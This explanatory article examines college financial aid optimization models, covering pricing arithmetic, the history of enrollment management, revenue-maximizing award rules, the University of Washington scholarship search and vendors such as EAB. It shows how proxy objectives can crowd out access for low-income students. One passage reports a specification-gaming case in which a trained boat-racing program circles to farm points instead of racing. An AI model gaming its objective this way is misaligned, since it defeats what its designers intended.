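# College financial aid optimizers as real-world cases of proxy objectives overriding stated goals

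## College pricing, student aid and proxy objectives

Financial aid optimization is the use of statistical models to decide how much scholarship money a college offers each admitted student. Hundreds of colleges in the United States do this, mostly with models bought from consultants and software firms, and the models usually optimize for enrollment or tuition revenue. Many of the same colleges describe their aid as a way to open higher education to people who could not otherwise afford it. How these two purposes might diverge depends on how American colleges set their prices. Unlike most sellers, a college publishes one high price and then gives most of the students who enroll discounts of different sizes.

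### One student's bill

A college's sticker price is the published cost of attending before any grants or scholarships. It covers tuition, housing, food, books and other expenses. *Trends in College Pricing and Student Aid 2026* (Ma, Warner and Edwards, 2026) puts the average sticker price for 2026-27 at $32,030 for in-state students at public four-year universities, $52,470 for out-of-state students at those universities, and $67,610 for students at private nonprofit four-year colleges.

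The next step is to estimate what the family can pay. The family reports its income, assets and size on a federal form, the FAFSA, and a formula set by law converts the answers into a number called the Student Aid Index. Federal Student Aid, the US Department of Education office that runs the federal aid programs, tells school counselors that financial need is, at its simplest, the cost of attendance minus that index.

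A chapter of the handbook that campus aid offices work from, Federal Student Aid's *Packaging Aid*, has a worked example with a bill of $12,500. That is low by current standards, but the arithmetic is easy to follow. The family's index is $2,500, so the student has $10,000 of need. Here are the handbook's figures, reordered so that the grants come first:

| Item | Amount | Left to cover |
|---|---|---|
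| Sticker price | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Pell Grant, the main federal grant for low-income students | $5,000 | $7,500 |
| Outside scholarship | $400 | $7,100 |
| Supplemental federal grant | $800 | $6,300 (net price) |
| Expected from the family | $2,500 | $3,800 (unmet need) |
| Wages from a federally subsidized job | $1,800 | $2,000 |
| Subsidized federal loan | $2,000 | $0 |

The net price is what the student pays after all grants and scholarships, here $6,300. The expected family contribution, the amount the family can supposedly pay, is $2,500. The remaining $3,800 is unmet need.

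The federal handbook uses a looser standard. In its example, the aid officer fills the $3,800 with a job and a loan and then treats the student's need as fully met. The student may also borrow up to $2,500 more in place of the family's contribution, which would cover the whole bill and leave the student with $4,500 of debt from a single year. A college can therefore keep a promise to "meet full need" partly with money that the student must earn or repay.

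*College Becoming Even Less Affordable* (Sanchez, 2026) reports an analysis by the National College Attainment Network, a group that promotes access to college. Even when it counted federal loans and summer wages as resources, alongside grants and family contributions, the network found an average shortfall of $1,801 at public four-year colleges in 2023-24. Only about a third of those colleges were affordable by its measure.

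The two federal grants in the example are need-based aid, which goes to students because their families cannot afford the cost. Merit aid is any grant that a college awards without regard to need. Some merit aid rewards achievement, but according to Brookings' *Financial aid for students without financial need*, many merit awards are mainly discounts to get students to enroll.

Whether a grant counts as need-based or merit aid depends on the college as much as on the family. Brookings gives the example of a family with an income of $200,000, which the federal formula might expect to pay around $50,000 a year. Based on average budgets for 2026-27, that family would have no need at an in-state public university, about $2,500 of need at an out-of-state one, and about $17,600 at a private college. A $10,000 scholarship would be merit aid at the in-state university, but the private college could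 call the same award need-based.

### What the college collects

Colleges track their yield, discount rate and net tuition revenue. Suppose a private college charges the average private tuition of $46,350, admits 1,000 applicants and enrolls 250. Its yield, the share of admitted students who enroll, is 25 percent, and its gross tuition is about $11.6 million. If it gives back 57.1 percent of that as its own scholarships, that percentage is its discount rate. Its net tuition revenue is the remainder, about $5 million, or just under $20,000 a student.

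The discount rate in this invented class is a real estimate for first-time undergraduates in 2025-26. It comes from a survey of 258 private nonprofit colleges by the National Association of College and University Business Officers, as reported by the trade news site Higher Ed Dive. The rate was 54.5 percent a year earlier. Nine in ten of these students received some grant from their college.

The discount rate includes only the college's own grants. A Pell Grant lowers the price to the student, but the college still receives the money, so $5,000 from the Pell program is worth the same to its budget as $5,000 from a parent. The rate is also the same whether a college gives half its tuition back to poor students or to rich ones, so it doesn't show who gets the discounts.

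Most colleges cannot ignore these numbers because they depend largely on what students pay. Brookings compared student payments with core educational spending at 722 four-year nonprofit colleges in 2024-25. At public flagships and other research-intensive public universities, spending averaged $37,179 a student, more than the $34,583 sticker price for state residents. Students with financial need paid $25,239 on average. State and federal money covers some of the difference, and students without need, especially those from other states, have to cover the rest. Private colleges get no state support and rely on their endowments if they have them. Only 36 colleges in the analysis, with 2.9 percent of the students, had endowments large enough to spend far more than they collected ($124,908 a student against $57,286).

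Public funding reduces public colleges' dependence on revenue from students but does not eliminate it. Students supplied 38.4 percent of these colleges' revenue in fiscal 2025, and more than half in 18 states, according to *Despite record $130.7 billion in public higher education appropriations* (2026), a release from SHEEO, the association of state higher education executives.

A college may discount tuition even for a family that could pay in full, because the family has other offers and a student who goes elsewhere brings in nothing. If a $15,000 scholarship persuades such a student to come, a college charging $46,350 gains $31,350 in tuition, but if the student would have come anyway, the college loses $15,000. A college could save a good deal of money by telling these two students apart before making its offers. Aid leveraging attempts this by setting each award according to how much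 it is likely to change enrollment and revenue.

### How enrollment management arose

Colleges once used aid differently. In the 1950s, the leaders of selective private colleges adopted need-based aid partly to stop bidding wars over the students they all wanted, according to New America's *ACE's Startling Discovery* (2021), by Stephen Burd, a critic of the enrollment management industry. Most colleges kept their admissions and aid offices at least partly separate, and public universities kept their prices low for everyone.

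Undergraduate enrollment grew from 3.6 million to 8 million in the 1960s. By the mid-1970s, colleges expected it to fall as the baby boom ended. Most had not yet seen a decline but were already recruiting harder. At Boston College, enrollment was already falling. In November 1974 its executive vice president, Frank Campanella, wrote a memo proposing to bring admissions, financial aid, the registrar and institutional research together to address the decline. AACRAO, the association of registrars and admissions officers, considers the memo the first known statement of enrollment management, which is the joint planning of recruitment, admission, pricing and aid to shape an incoming class. The term first appeared in print in 1976, which *3 Takeaways on Enrollment Management* (Alonso, 2026) gives as the reason the field marked its fiftieth anniversary in 2026.

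Financial aid was part of the plan early. John Maguire, who ran admissions at Boston College in those years and later founded a consulting firm, described the turnaround in *The History and Future of Enrollment Management*, a slide presentation by Maguire and Maguire. The action plan included a step to "orient financial aid to willingness to pay as well as affordability." The need formula is meant to measure affordability, but a wealthy family with three good offers may be less willing to pay than a poorer family with one. The Maguires report that applications tripled and new enrollments rose by 30 percent over ten years. Their account covers one college, has no comparison group, and comes from people with a stake in the method, but other colleges found it persuasive.

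Three pressures pushed colleges toward using aid to recruit students in the 1980s. The first was a shrinking pool of high school graduates. The second was that federal aid did not keep up with tuition. The Reagan administration pressed Congress to cut student aid, and although spending on Pell Grants still doubled over the decade, from $2.4 billion to $4.8 billion, tuition rose faster. The third was the college ranking that *U.S. News & World Report* launched in 1983, which was first based on a survey of college presidents and by the end of the decade used a set of simple metrics. The ranking gave colleges a public reason to want students with high test scores, and merit aid helped attract them. Around 1980, half of all colleges were already recruiting students with scholarships that disregarded need. Burd argues in New America's *New Book Aims to Bring the Enrollment Management Industry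 Out of the Shadows* (2024) that once some colleges used aid to compete for students, others found it hard not to do the same, and consulting firms emerged to advise them.

Public universities followed later. States cut their support, especially in recessions, and the universities raised tuition and began to fund their own grants. At first they used these grants mainly to meet students' financial need. Then, according to Burd, the consultants showed flagship universities how to use the same money to attract affluent out-of-state students, who pay much higher tuition.

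Burd puts much of the blame on the industry, while Don Hossler, a scholar who helped define the field, puts more weight on governments. His encyclopedia entry, *Enrollment Management in Higher Education*, traces the practice to states that came to see a degree as a private benefit and left colleges to raise more of their budgets from tuition. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since colleges' need for money created demand for the firms' services. The funding explanation needs some qualification today, because state and local support per student was 9.2 percent higher in 2025 than in 2008 after inflation, by SHEEO's figures, though 24 states were still below their 2008 level. The longer shift toward tuition is clearer. Since 1980, net tuition and fee revenue per student at public colleges has more than doubled in 41 states.

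The field's definition of enrollment management also changed. In 1990 Hossler and his colleague John Bean defined it as activities that let colleges "exert more influence over their student enrollments." Their 2001 revision, which Hossler reprints in AACRAO's *Handbook of Strategic Enrollment Management*, adds influence over "total net tuition revenue." Other practitioners' definitions omit revenue and refer to fulfilling the institution's mission.

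### What colleges say they are for

The mission of many public universities originates in a statute. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave states federal land to endow colleges for "the liberal and practical education of the industrial classes." Arizona State University's charter has a more recent version of this goal, describing an institution "measured not by whom it excludes, but by whom it includes." Private colleges are more likely to state the goal as a promise about money. Boston College, where enrollment management began, considers US applicants without regard to their ability to pay and promises to meet the full demonstrated need of those it admits.

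Arizona State's stated goal gives a direction but no numerical target. An auditor could check a full-need pledge student by student, once the college had said whether loans count toward meeting need. But the pledge covers only the students a college admits, so a college could honor it while enrolling very few students from poor families.

Access is also never the only goal. According to Hossler, the purposes of the aid office are to provide need-based aid so that students can attend the college of their choice, and to attract students with the academic ability and talents that the college is looking for. The publisher's description of the AACRAO handbook lists revenue, access, diversity and prestige as goals for managers to balance. Access depends on solvency, because a college that runs out of money cannot offer access to anyone. Administrators who defend merit aid often argue that the students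 it attracts help to pay for the rest, a claim that has to be checked against each college's accounts.

### Proxy objectives and specification gaming

A model cannot optimize "whom it includes" until someone chooses a number to represent it. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of a goal that is harder to measure. A college that cared about access might count the Pell Grant recipients in each entering class. The count is easy to get and tracks the goal reasonably well, but it leaves out students whose families earn slightly too much to qualify and includes recipients who borrow heavily and drop out.

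Using a proxy can be reasonable and is often unavoidable. Problems start when someone tries hard to raise the number, because the easiest way to raise it may not serve the goal. Artificial intelligence researchers call a bad case of this "specification gaming", which means scoring well on an objective as written while failing to do what its designers intended.

In a standard laboratory example from 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players understand the goal as finishing the course ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers trained the program to maximize those points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats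 and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored about 20 percent higher than human players on average.

The program did what it was trained to do, which was to raise its score. The researchers had wrongly assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The example is clear because they chose the objective themselves and nobody doubts what they wanted. At a college, the trustees, the aid director and the finance office may each want something different from the same scholarship budget, and an outside firm may have built the model.

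## How an aid model predicts enrollment and sets awards

Most aid models work in two stages. First, a statistical model trained on past applicants estimates how likely each newly admitted student is to enroll if offered a given award. Then college staff, a consultant or a search program uses those estimates to compare award schedules, which list how much to offer each student, and picks the one with the best predicted result.

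### Predicting who will enroll

The college or its vendor starts with a table of past applicants that records whether each one enrolled. According to Brookings' *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education*, the table typically also includes each applicant's high school grades, test scores, home location, FAFSA data and the aid they received. Many colleges also track interest, for example by counting the recruitment events an applicant attended or measuring the share of the college's emails they read.

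Colleges differ in what else they include in their models. *Optimizing Financial Aid Allocation to Improve Access and Affordability to Higher Education* (Phan, Wright and Decent, 2022) describes a University of Memphis model that used the distance from each applicant's home to the university and to its main competitors, and how many of the admitted students from the applicant's high school had enrolled over the previous five years. It left out demographic variables to avoid bias. *Evaluating Machine Learning Techniques for Enrollment Prediction in Higher Education* (Klauth, 2026) describes models for a small private university that included race and sex, along with campus visits, sports recruitment and the number of personal text messages staff had sent.

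Vendors most often cite logistic regression as their method. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score called the log-odds, and converts that score into a probability. A score of 0 means a 50 percent chance of enrolling, −2 means about 12 percent, and +1 means about 73 percent. For setting awards, the important weight is the one on aid, the slope *b*. If *b* is 0.0001 per dollar, an extra $1,000 adds 0.1 to the score, which raises a student's chance of enrolling from 50 percent to about 52.5 percent, or from 12 percent to about 13. Some colleges instead use decision trees or neural networks, which can capture differences in how kinds of students respond to aid without anyone specifying those differences in advance.

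Once the model exists, staff can change any admitted student's award and see the new probability that the student will enroll. In the second stage, they do this for the whole class at once.

### Comparing award schedules

Usually an aid officer or consultant proposes a schedule, runs it through the model, looks at the predicted class and revises the schedule. In a simple example from Brookings, the college ranks students by grades and SAT scores and gives $5,000 to the bottom third, $10,000 to the middle third and $15,000 to the top third. Real schedules may also divide students by high school, distance from campus, Pell Grant eligibility or expected family contribution. Staff can still adjust individual offers afterwards, perhaps because a rival college has offered more. *Financial Aid Optimization*, a sales page from the consulting firm Carnegie, describes much the same process today, in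 which analysts model yield and retention, then use custom software to test ways of awarding aid.

Staff have only days or weeks to test award schedules, so they can try far fewer than a search program, which can try thousands. The program needs the list of admitted students, the prediction model, a set of constraints and a single number to maximize. An aid officer can prefer a predicted class with less revenue and more Pell Grant recipients without saying how many dollars a recipient is worth. Before a program can make that comparison, someone has to put revenue and Pell Grant recipients on one scale or turn one of them into a constraint.

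In *JANOS*, Bergman, Huang and colleagues (2019) formalized the problem to demonstrate their optimization software. The program chooses an award between $0 and $25,000 for each student to maximize the sum of the predicted probabilities of enrolling, with the awards offered averaging at most $2,000 a student. They compared its solution with a simple rule that gives the full $25,000 to the students whose probabilities respond most to aid, until the money runs out. With 500 students, the simple rule spends the whole budget on 40 of them. The program produced an expected class of 445.0, against 437.6 for the simple rule, and the gain came entirely from dividing the same budget differently. The students were invented, and nearly nine in ten were predicted to enroll, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what a real college would gain.

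Brookings found the by-hand approach more common and could not tell how widely colleges used algorithmic search. Practitioners are at least teaching each other the technique. Hanser, of the University of Utah, presented *Optimizing Financial Aid Strategies via an Evolutionary Algorithm* in a conference session, showing how colleges could allocate aid with the kind of program used in the University of Washington study below.

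### The revenue rule

Suppose the number to maximize is money. Let *T* be tuition, *c* the cost of educating one more student, *a* the award, and *p(a)* the probability that the student enrolls with that award. A student who enrolls leaves the college with a surplus of *T − c − a*. A student who goes elsewhere brings in nothing and costs nothing. The expected surplus from one student is therefore

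*p(a) × (T − c − a)*

and the college wants the largest possible sum of this over all the students it has admitted. If it has no limit on total aid, it can solve the problem one student at a time.

Raising an award by a dollar makes the student slightly more likely to come, which is worth *p′(a) × (T − c − a)*, where *p′(a)* is the increase in probability per dollar. It also costs the college a dollar whenever the student enrolls, including when the student would have come anyway, so the expected cost is *p(a)*. At the best award the two are equal:

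*p′(a) × (T − c − a) = p(a)*

On a logistic curve with slope *b*, *p′(a)* equals *b × p × (1 − p)*. Substituting this and rearranging gives

*T − c − a = 1 / (b(1 − p))*

The left side is what the college keeps from a student who enrolls. The right side is larger when *p* is high or *b* is low, so the college keeps more from students who are keen to enroll and from students who care little about price. The equation holds only when the best award is above zero. For some students the college would ideally charge more than full tuition, and since it can't, it offers them no aid.

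In one example, tuition is $30,000, the cost is $6,000 and the slope is 0.0001 per dollar. A hesitant student has log-odds of −2 without aid, or a 12 percent chance of enrolling. The first dollar of aid costs 12 cents on average and brings in 25 cents, so it is worth offering. The expected cost and gain of another dollar become equal at an award of about $10,200. The student's chance of enrolling is then 27 percent, and the expected surplus has risen from about $2,860 to about $3,770.

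A keen student has log-odds of +1 without aid, or a 73 percent chance of enrolling. The first dollar of aid costs the college an expected 73 cents and brings in only 47, so this student gets nothing. With these figures, anyone with more than a 58 percent chance of enrolling at full price gets no award. Financial need affects the award only through its effect on *p*.

A second example shows what that can mean for a low-income student. Tuition and cost are the same, and the college has $25,000 to offer. Five affluent students each have a 30 percent chance of enrolling at full price and a 40 percent chance with a $5,000 award. Giving all five the award raises their expected surplus from $36,000 (5 × 0.30 × $24,000) to $38,000 (5 × 0.40 × $19,000).

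The sixth student comes from a low-income family and can pay $5,000, including any federal grants. This student has a 60 percent chance of enrolling with a $25,000 award and cannot enroll with less. If the student enrolls, the college receives $5,000 and spends $6,000, so the offer has an expected loss of 0.60 × $1,000, or $600.

A college that follows the rule makes the five small offers and drops the low-income student, because the only award large enough to help that student costs more than the student brings in. Nobody set up the program to avoid poor students, and the model may not have a column for income.

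The choice of objective matters a great deal here. The table shows the expected change from each way of offering the $25,000:

| What the college maximizes | Five awards of $5,000 | One award of $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus after costs | +$2,000 | −$600 |
| Net tuition revenue | +$5,000 | +$3,000 |
| Number of students | +0.5 | +0.6 |

Net tuition revenue leaves out the cost of educating the student. A college that maximized this revenue would make all six offers if it had the money, but with only $25,000 it would still choose the affluent students. A college that maximized enrollment would choose the low-income student, but only because this budget limits the aid it offers rather than the aid it spends. The college pays nothing when a student declines an award, so it expects to spend $10,000 on the five small awards and $15,000 on the large one. The small awards bring in more students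 per dollar spent.

The figures are invented, and the result also depends on the assumed cost. A college with empty classrooms and dormitory beds might spend only $4,000 on one more student. The offer to the low-income student would then have an expected surplus of $600 instead of a loss. Phan and colleagues cite a 2006 model by Sugrue and others with a similar objective, which maximized net revenue subject to a budget and to targets for enrollment and average SAT scores.

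### The University of Washington study

*Leveraging large-scale educational data to examine the freshman experience using machine learning*, Aulck's 2019 doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, gives the fullest public account of an algorithmic search that a college actually used. Aulck, Dev Nambi and Jevin West published the work as *Increasing Enrollment by Optimizing Scholarship Allocations Using Machine Learning and Genetic Algorithms* (2020). The scholarship was merit aid meant to enroll as many out-of-state freshmen as possible while maintaining academic standards. The search maximized enrollment, so its objective was close to the scholarship's purpose. The case shows how the method works, but it is not an example of a model overriding an access goal.

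Outside consultants designed the award schedules until the university brought the work in-house for the class entering in 2018. The researchers had records of 72,589 out-of-state applicants from 2014 to 2017, of whom 5,081 enrolled. They built 108 inputs from admissions applications and FAFSA forms. The inputs included family income but not race or gender. Aid entered the model through a single variable, tuition minus all of a student's grants and scholarships.

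They tested seven classifiers and chose gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. On applicants kept out of the training data, its predictions were right 93.1 percent of the time, but predicting that nobody would enroll would have been right 92.8 percent of the time. A more informative measure is the chance that the model ranks a random applicant who enrolled above a random one who did not. This was 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But the data included applicants whom the university had rejected, and the model had no input to identify them. Aulck acknowledges that many of the people it correctly predicted would not enroll had not been admitted.

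The researchers ran the search on the 9,479 students admitted in 2017. They ranked the students by the admissions office's academic score, using grades and then test scores to break ties, and divided the ranking into 20 equal bins. Everyone in a bin would get the same award, and no bin could get less than the bin below it. Awards had to be multiples of $300 so that they would split evenly across three terms. With 21 possible awards, these rules allow about 138 billion schedules.

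The researchers searched possible award schedules with a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modeled on natural selection. The program generated 1,000 random schedules and scored each by its predicted enrollment. It kept the best 10 percent, then made new schedules by swapping runs of awards between pairs of those and changing some awards at random. After 20 rounds, the researchers took the schedule with the highest score.

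Administrators set limits on the total amount offered, the amount students would accept, the share of students with awards and the smallest award. The program enforced the first three limits by lowering the score of any schedule that broke them. For example, a schedule that went 10 percent over budget had its score multiplied by (1/1.1)², or about 0.83. These three limits were not strict, because a large enough gain in predicted enrollment could have outweighed the penalty.

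The way the program counted students could also have distorted the search. To make predicted totals match real ones, the researchers counted a student as enrolling if the estimated probability was above 22 percent. If the search scored schedules this way, as the dissertation indicates, an award that raised a student's probability from 21 to 23 percent added one student to the predicted class, while an award that raised it from 30 to 60 percent added none. The published results do not show whether this affected the final awards.

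The search favored small awards, so after seeing early results, the administrators halved the minimum award they had set, which was worth 8 to 12 percent of tuition. This created a new tier worth 4 to 8 percent. The administrators then adjusted the schedule again, and in the final version 11 percent of admitted students got the smallest award and 17 percent got nothing.

Yield for out-of-state students had been 10 to 12 percent in the previous four years. The model predicted 13.9 percent for 2018, and the actual figure was 14.8 percent. Aulck reports an increase of 23.3 percent, which is correct for a rise from 12 percent, the top of the earlier range. Brookings gives the starting point as 12.1 percent, which would make the increase 22.3 percent. Either way, the gain was just under three percentage points, or about 265 students if the university admitted as many as in 2017. Aulck puts the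 extra tuition at millions of dollars a year.

It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the new awards, because the university had no comparison group in 2018. Aulck says that establishing cause would need a controlled experiment. In a later chapter of the dissertation, Aulck also counts 1,030 enrollments from the same entering class among 8,177 admitted students with available data, a yield of 12.6 percent rather than 14.8 percent. Missing records might account for the difference, but Aulck does not reconcile the two figures. A rise from 12 to 12.6 percent would be a gain of only 5 percent.

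In the later chapter, Aulck also tested whether larger awards changed students' decisions. Students just above and just below a cut-off in the academic ranking were very similar but got different awards, so a jump in enrollment at the cut-off would suggest that the money made a difference. Aulck examined three of the five cut-offs. In one version of the analysis, moving from the smallest award to the next raised enrollment by about 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 26). That effect is suspiciously large, because only about one in eight students in the higher tier enrolled. At the next cut-off, the estimated effect was close to zero. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and they changed with the number of students included on each side of the cut-off.

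Sarafraz, Sarafraz and colleagues (2015) had already combined the same two techniques at Southern Illinois University Carbondale. In *Student Yield Maximization Using Genetic Algorithm on a Predictive Enrollment Neural Network*, they used a neural network to predict enrollment and a genetic algorithm to find the scholarship schedule that maximized it. Aulck reports that they had 4,082 observations and six inputs. The simulation predicted a substantial rise in yield and, like the Washington search, favored smaller scholarships. According to a Tech Policy Press article with the same title as the Brookings report, the university never used the schedule because its leadership changed.

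A simulated gain is weak evidence because the same neural network guides the search and evaluates the result. A search through thousands of schedules tends to select those whose results the model overestimates. Other public evidence is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence and Cost Reduction in Public Higher Education* (Tzanoulinou, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found only two on optimizing scholarships or aid.

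### Why the estimates can be wrong

A model can predict enrollment very well and still be useless for setting awards. Klauth trained four models on students admitted to the small private university from 2018 to 2023 and tested them on those admitted in 2024. All four scored about 0.97 on the ranking measure where the Washington model scored 0.85. But the most important inputs in the highest-scoring model were the number of personal texts from staff, whether the student had visited campus, and whether the university had marked the student as no longer interested. The last input nearly records the outcome itself, and staff probably exchange more texts with students who already plan to come.

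Klauth left out merit scholarships because they had so little predictive value. A model without them can help an admissions office decide whom to call, but it can't show how a student would respond to a larger award. Klauth suggests that colleges with limited scholarship money could use the more precise models to direct it to the students most likely to enroll. Many of those students would enroll without a scholarship, so they are the wrong group to target under the revenue rule.

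A model that does include awards can still misjudge their effect, because colleges did not hand out past awards at random. In Washington's 2018 class, 17 percent of the students with no scholarship enrolled, compared with 6 percent of those with the largest scholarships. The university gave the largest scholarships to its strongest applicants, who probably had the most offers from elsewhere, so the scholarships presumably did not cause the lower enrollment rate. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor affects both the award and the student's decision, so the raw comparison doesn't show the award's effect. A model can adjust for grades and test scores but not for rival offers that the college has no record of.

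Confounding can also make aid look more effective than it is. Suppose a college raises its offer to students who ask for more, and those who ask are mainly students who already want to come. In the college's records, students with larger awards will then enroll more often, even if the extra money changed few decisions. The Washington data may have had a similar problem. Rejected applicants got nothing from the scholarship fund and could not enroll, so including them could have strengthened the apparent link between aid and enrollment.

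Errors in the estimated slope can be expensive. Suppose the true slope in the first worked example is 0.00005, half the estimate. The best award for the hesitant student is then about $1,100, not $10,200. If the college still offers $10,200, its expected surplus is about $2,540, less than the $2,860 it could expect with no award.

Retraining the model every year does not necessarily fix this. *Optimizing Financial Aid Packaging Through Data Science/Variables, Probabilities, and Enrollment Likelihood* (Flynn and Hussain, 2023), a set of slides from the consulting firm Ruffalo Noel Levitz, describes measuring the effect of aid with two years of historical data. If a college has been a client for longer than that, an earlier version of the model may have shaped every award in those data. If that version never recommended $25,000 for students like the low-income student in the second example,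 the records will show only that such students do not enroll. The next model will have no evidence about the award that would have brought them in and may well repeat the pattern. Washington had somewhat better data because its consultants' schedules had changed a great deal from year to year.

Predictions for individual students are also weak. Brookings notes that 80 percent of applicants apply to at least three colleges and 36 percent to seven or more, and no college knows what the others will offer. Predictions for the whole class are more useful because random errors partly cancel out. If 1,000 admitted students each have a 25 percent chance of enrolling, the class will usually be within about 27 of the expected 250. But errors in the same direction do not cancel. Klauth's models predicted between 283 and 315 students for 2024, and 258 enrolled. Part of the reason may be that changes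 to the FAFSA disrupted aid offers that year, while the models were trained on years without that disruption.

Assigning awards randomly would remove much of the confounding, because students with different awards would then differ only by chance. In *Evaluating the Impact of Entrance Awards on Yield Rates Using Machine Learning*, Ondrus and De (2025) call this the most effective method but inadvisable under the regulations that apply to their institution, a public polytechnic in Edmonton, Canada. They instead trained a model on data from before the polytechnic introduced a C$1,000 entrance award. After correcting for the model's bias, they estimated that 71 percent of the 119 recipients would have enrolled without the award, whereas 92 percent enrolled with it. Students who received no award enrolled at about the predicted rate, which supports the method. The implied response to money is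 about 15 times as strong as the slope in the examples above, so a college can assume little from another college's results.

Ondrus and De also cite a 2022 study by Firoozi that did use random assignment. In that study, merit scholarships raised enrollment among disadvantaged students and slightly reduced it among advantaged ones. If that were generally true, a college that only wanted revenue might earn more by moving some of its merit aid to poorer students, as long as they could still pay more than it cost to educate them. The college could not learn this from its own records if it had never offered them such aid.

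## How consultants and software firms shaped the objective

Most private colleges hire an outside firm to optimize their aid. EAB, one of the two largest such firms, surveyed enrollment managers and found that 68 percent of private colleges outsourced the work completely and another 21 percent outsourced part of it. At public universities, the figures were 14 and 19 percent, and 44 percent did not optimize aid at all. EAB published these results in *Strategic Use of Grant Aid, 101*, a 2018 primer for college leaders that is partly a sales document but also describes how a consulting engagement works.

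### From student records to an award grid

A contract often combines a prediction model, software for testing award schedules, and consultants who help the college choose one. Many firms also sell recruitment services. The College of Charleston, a public university in South Carolina, has paid EAB about $500,000 a year for marketing help and the names of prospective students, according to Ron Lieber's 2025 *New York Times* investigation, reprinted by People Daily as *How private equity and data shapes college costs*. Aid optimization brings in a fairly small share of revenue at both EAB and its main rival, Ruffalo Noel Levitz (RNL).

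EAB divides its work into three phases. Analysts first study the college's records of past admitted students to see how many enrolled at each award level. The college and the firm then draft an award policy and test it against the model. Once offers go out, they watch the responses and can still adjust the policy before the season ends.

The award policy is usually a grid that sorts students by academic rank and financial need. EAB's sample grid has 25 cells, and Lieber reports that some may have 40 or more. The sample awards look like this:

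| Academic rank | Merit award | Share of need met, for students with need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | $10,000 | 55% |
| 2 | $12,000 | 55% |
| 3 | $15,000 | 60% |
| 4 | $17,000 | 65–70% |
| 5 (highest) | $20,000 | 70–75% |

The merit award is the same at every level of need, so a top-ranked student from a wealthy family gets $20,000.

EAB's model uses up to 200 variables to predict who will enroll. The House Judiciary Committee's *Republicans Demand Information From Firms That Help Set College Prices* (2025), a reposted news article, says colleges can use these variables to set an individual student's price. EAB says instead that the variables only forecast the results of a policy, and that awards depend on need, academic ability and residency. The variables can still affect prices indirectly, because the forecasts help the college decide which award grid to adopt.

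EAB's process starts with senior leaders choosing the objective by ranking the college's goals. EAB suggests they ask, for example, how much revenue they would give up to enroll more high-ability students, and whether they could accept missing the revenue target if the college met all its others. It calls revenue, academic profile and diversity an "iron triangle" because improving one often worsens the others. *What College Admissions Offices Really Want* (Tough, 2019) quotes the head of enrollment at Trinity College in Connecticut on the same problem: "You've got to pick which goals you're going to pursue."

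The college formally chooses the objective, but a firm can influence that choice by how it explains the problem. In EAB's introductory example, a college charges $10,000 and admits 100 students. With no aid, 15 enroll and the college collects $150,000. If it offers everyone $2,000, 30 enroll and it collects $240,000. If it offers $5,000, 40 enroll and it collects $200,000. EAB calls the amount that brings in the most revenue the "sweet spot", and on a graph of the same idea it labels any larger amount "too much aid". A college that wanted to enroll as many students as possible would prefer the $5,000 offer.

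EAB adds that revenue is never the only goal. It suggests ways to include other goals, such as adding points to the academic rank of students whose parents did not attend college. These adjust a method it has already explained in terms of revenue.

### What the firms promise

Vendors' marketing shows what they promise, though it is weak evidence of their results. In 2021 Brookings found that vendors all offered to find the "minimum amount of aid necessary" to meet a college's enrollment goals. EAB promises on its current website that every aid dollar will further a college's "enrollment and net tuition revenue goals." EAB's *The End of Grad PLUS* (2026) makes a similar pitch to graduate programs whose students are losing access to a federal loan program. EAB executive Madeleine Rhyneer called aid optimization "a form of arbitrage" on a company podcast that Lieber quotes.

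Liaison, another vendor, puts more emphasis on students, describing aid leveraging as a way to help them afford college and higher net tuition as a "by-product". But it also promises to award exactly enough to secure each student's enrollment "without over-awarding", which is much the same as promising to award the minimum necessary.

The clearest evidence about an objective comes from Othot, whose software searches for award schedules automatically. According to Brookings, its default setting minimized scholarship aid while maintaining enrollment. If every student faces the same tuition before aid and the number of students is fixed, each dollar cut from aid adds a dollar to net tuition revenue. The default was therefore close to maximizing that revenue with enrollment as a constraint, which favors students who will enroll for small awards. A college could choose a different setting, but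 Brookings does not report how many did.

EAB told Brookings that it often considers diversity, academic profile and access along with revenue. That may be true, but vendors' case studies are mainly about enrollment and money. Othot says its analytics brought 173 more freshmen to the New Jersey Institute of Technology without a corresponding rise in aid. EAB takes credit for a 33 percent increase in net tuition at "Aster University", where the discount rate fell from about 22 percent to about 16 percent.

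Aster is probably a pseudonym, since EAB's *Grow Revenue and Enrollment with Optimized Aid* (2026) names other clients after flowers. At "Iris Law", net tuition revenue rose from $3.2 million in 2024 to $5.1 million in 2025. "Orchid Graduate School" doubled its enrollment without spending more on aid.

These results could also reflect new programs, better marketing or a larger pool of applicants. At Aster, smaller discounts explain only a little of the 33 percent gain. Cutting the discount rate from 22 to 16 percent raises the share of tuition the college keeps from 78 to 84 percent, an increase of about 8 percent. The rest must have come from more students or higher sticker prices. At Orchid, average aid per student must have fallen by at least half, but individual students did not necessarily get a worse deal. The new students may have received small awards, and some may have turned down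 even smaller ones elsewhere.

Firms also choose which clients to write about, and they are unlikely to feature one like the College of Saint Rose in Albany, New York. The college paid EAB and an affiliate more than $6.4 million over at least eight years, according to AFT's *Higher Education Consultants Report* (2026). Its enrollment fell by 36 percent between 2019 and 2023, and it then announced that it would close. The AFT, a teachers' union, campaigns against such consultants, and the college might have lost these students with any adviser or none.

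### Ownership and reach

The industry's two largest firms took their current shape in 2014. EAB bought the recruitment firm Royall & Company for $850 million that year, and RuffaloCODY merged with Noel-Levitz to form RNL. Private equity firms have since invested in both. EAB (2021) announced that BC Partners would invest in the company alongside Vista Equity Partners. In October 2025, Encoura (2025), a data and research company for colleges, announced that it had bought RNL. Encoura belongs to Nexus Capital Management, according to Tyton Partners, which advised RNL on the sale.

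Both groups are still growing. In January 2026 EAB bought Hybrid, a British marketing firm with AI tools (EAB, 2026). A month later Encoura completed its purchase of software from Anthology that colleges use to recruit students and support them until they graduate (Encoura, 2026).

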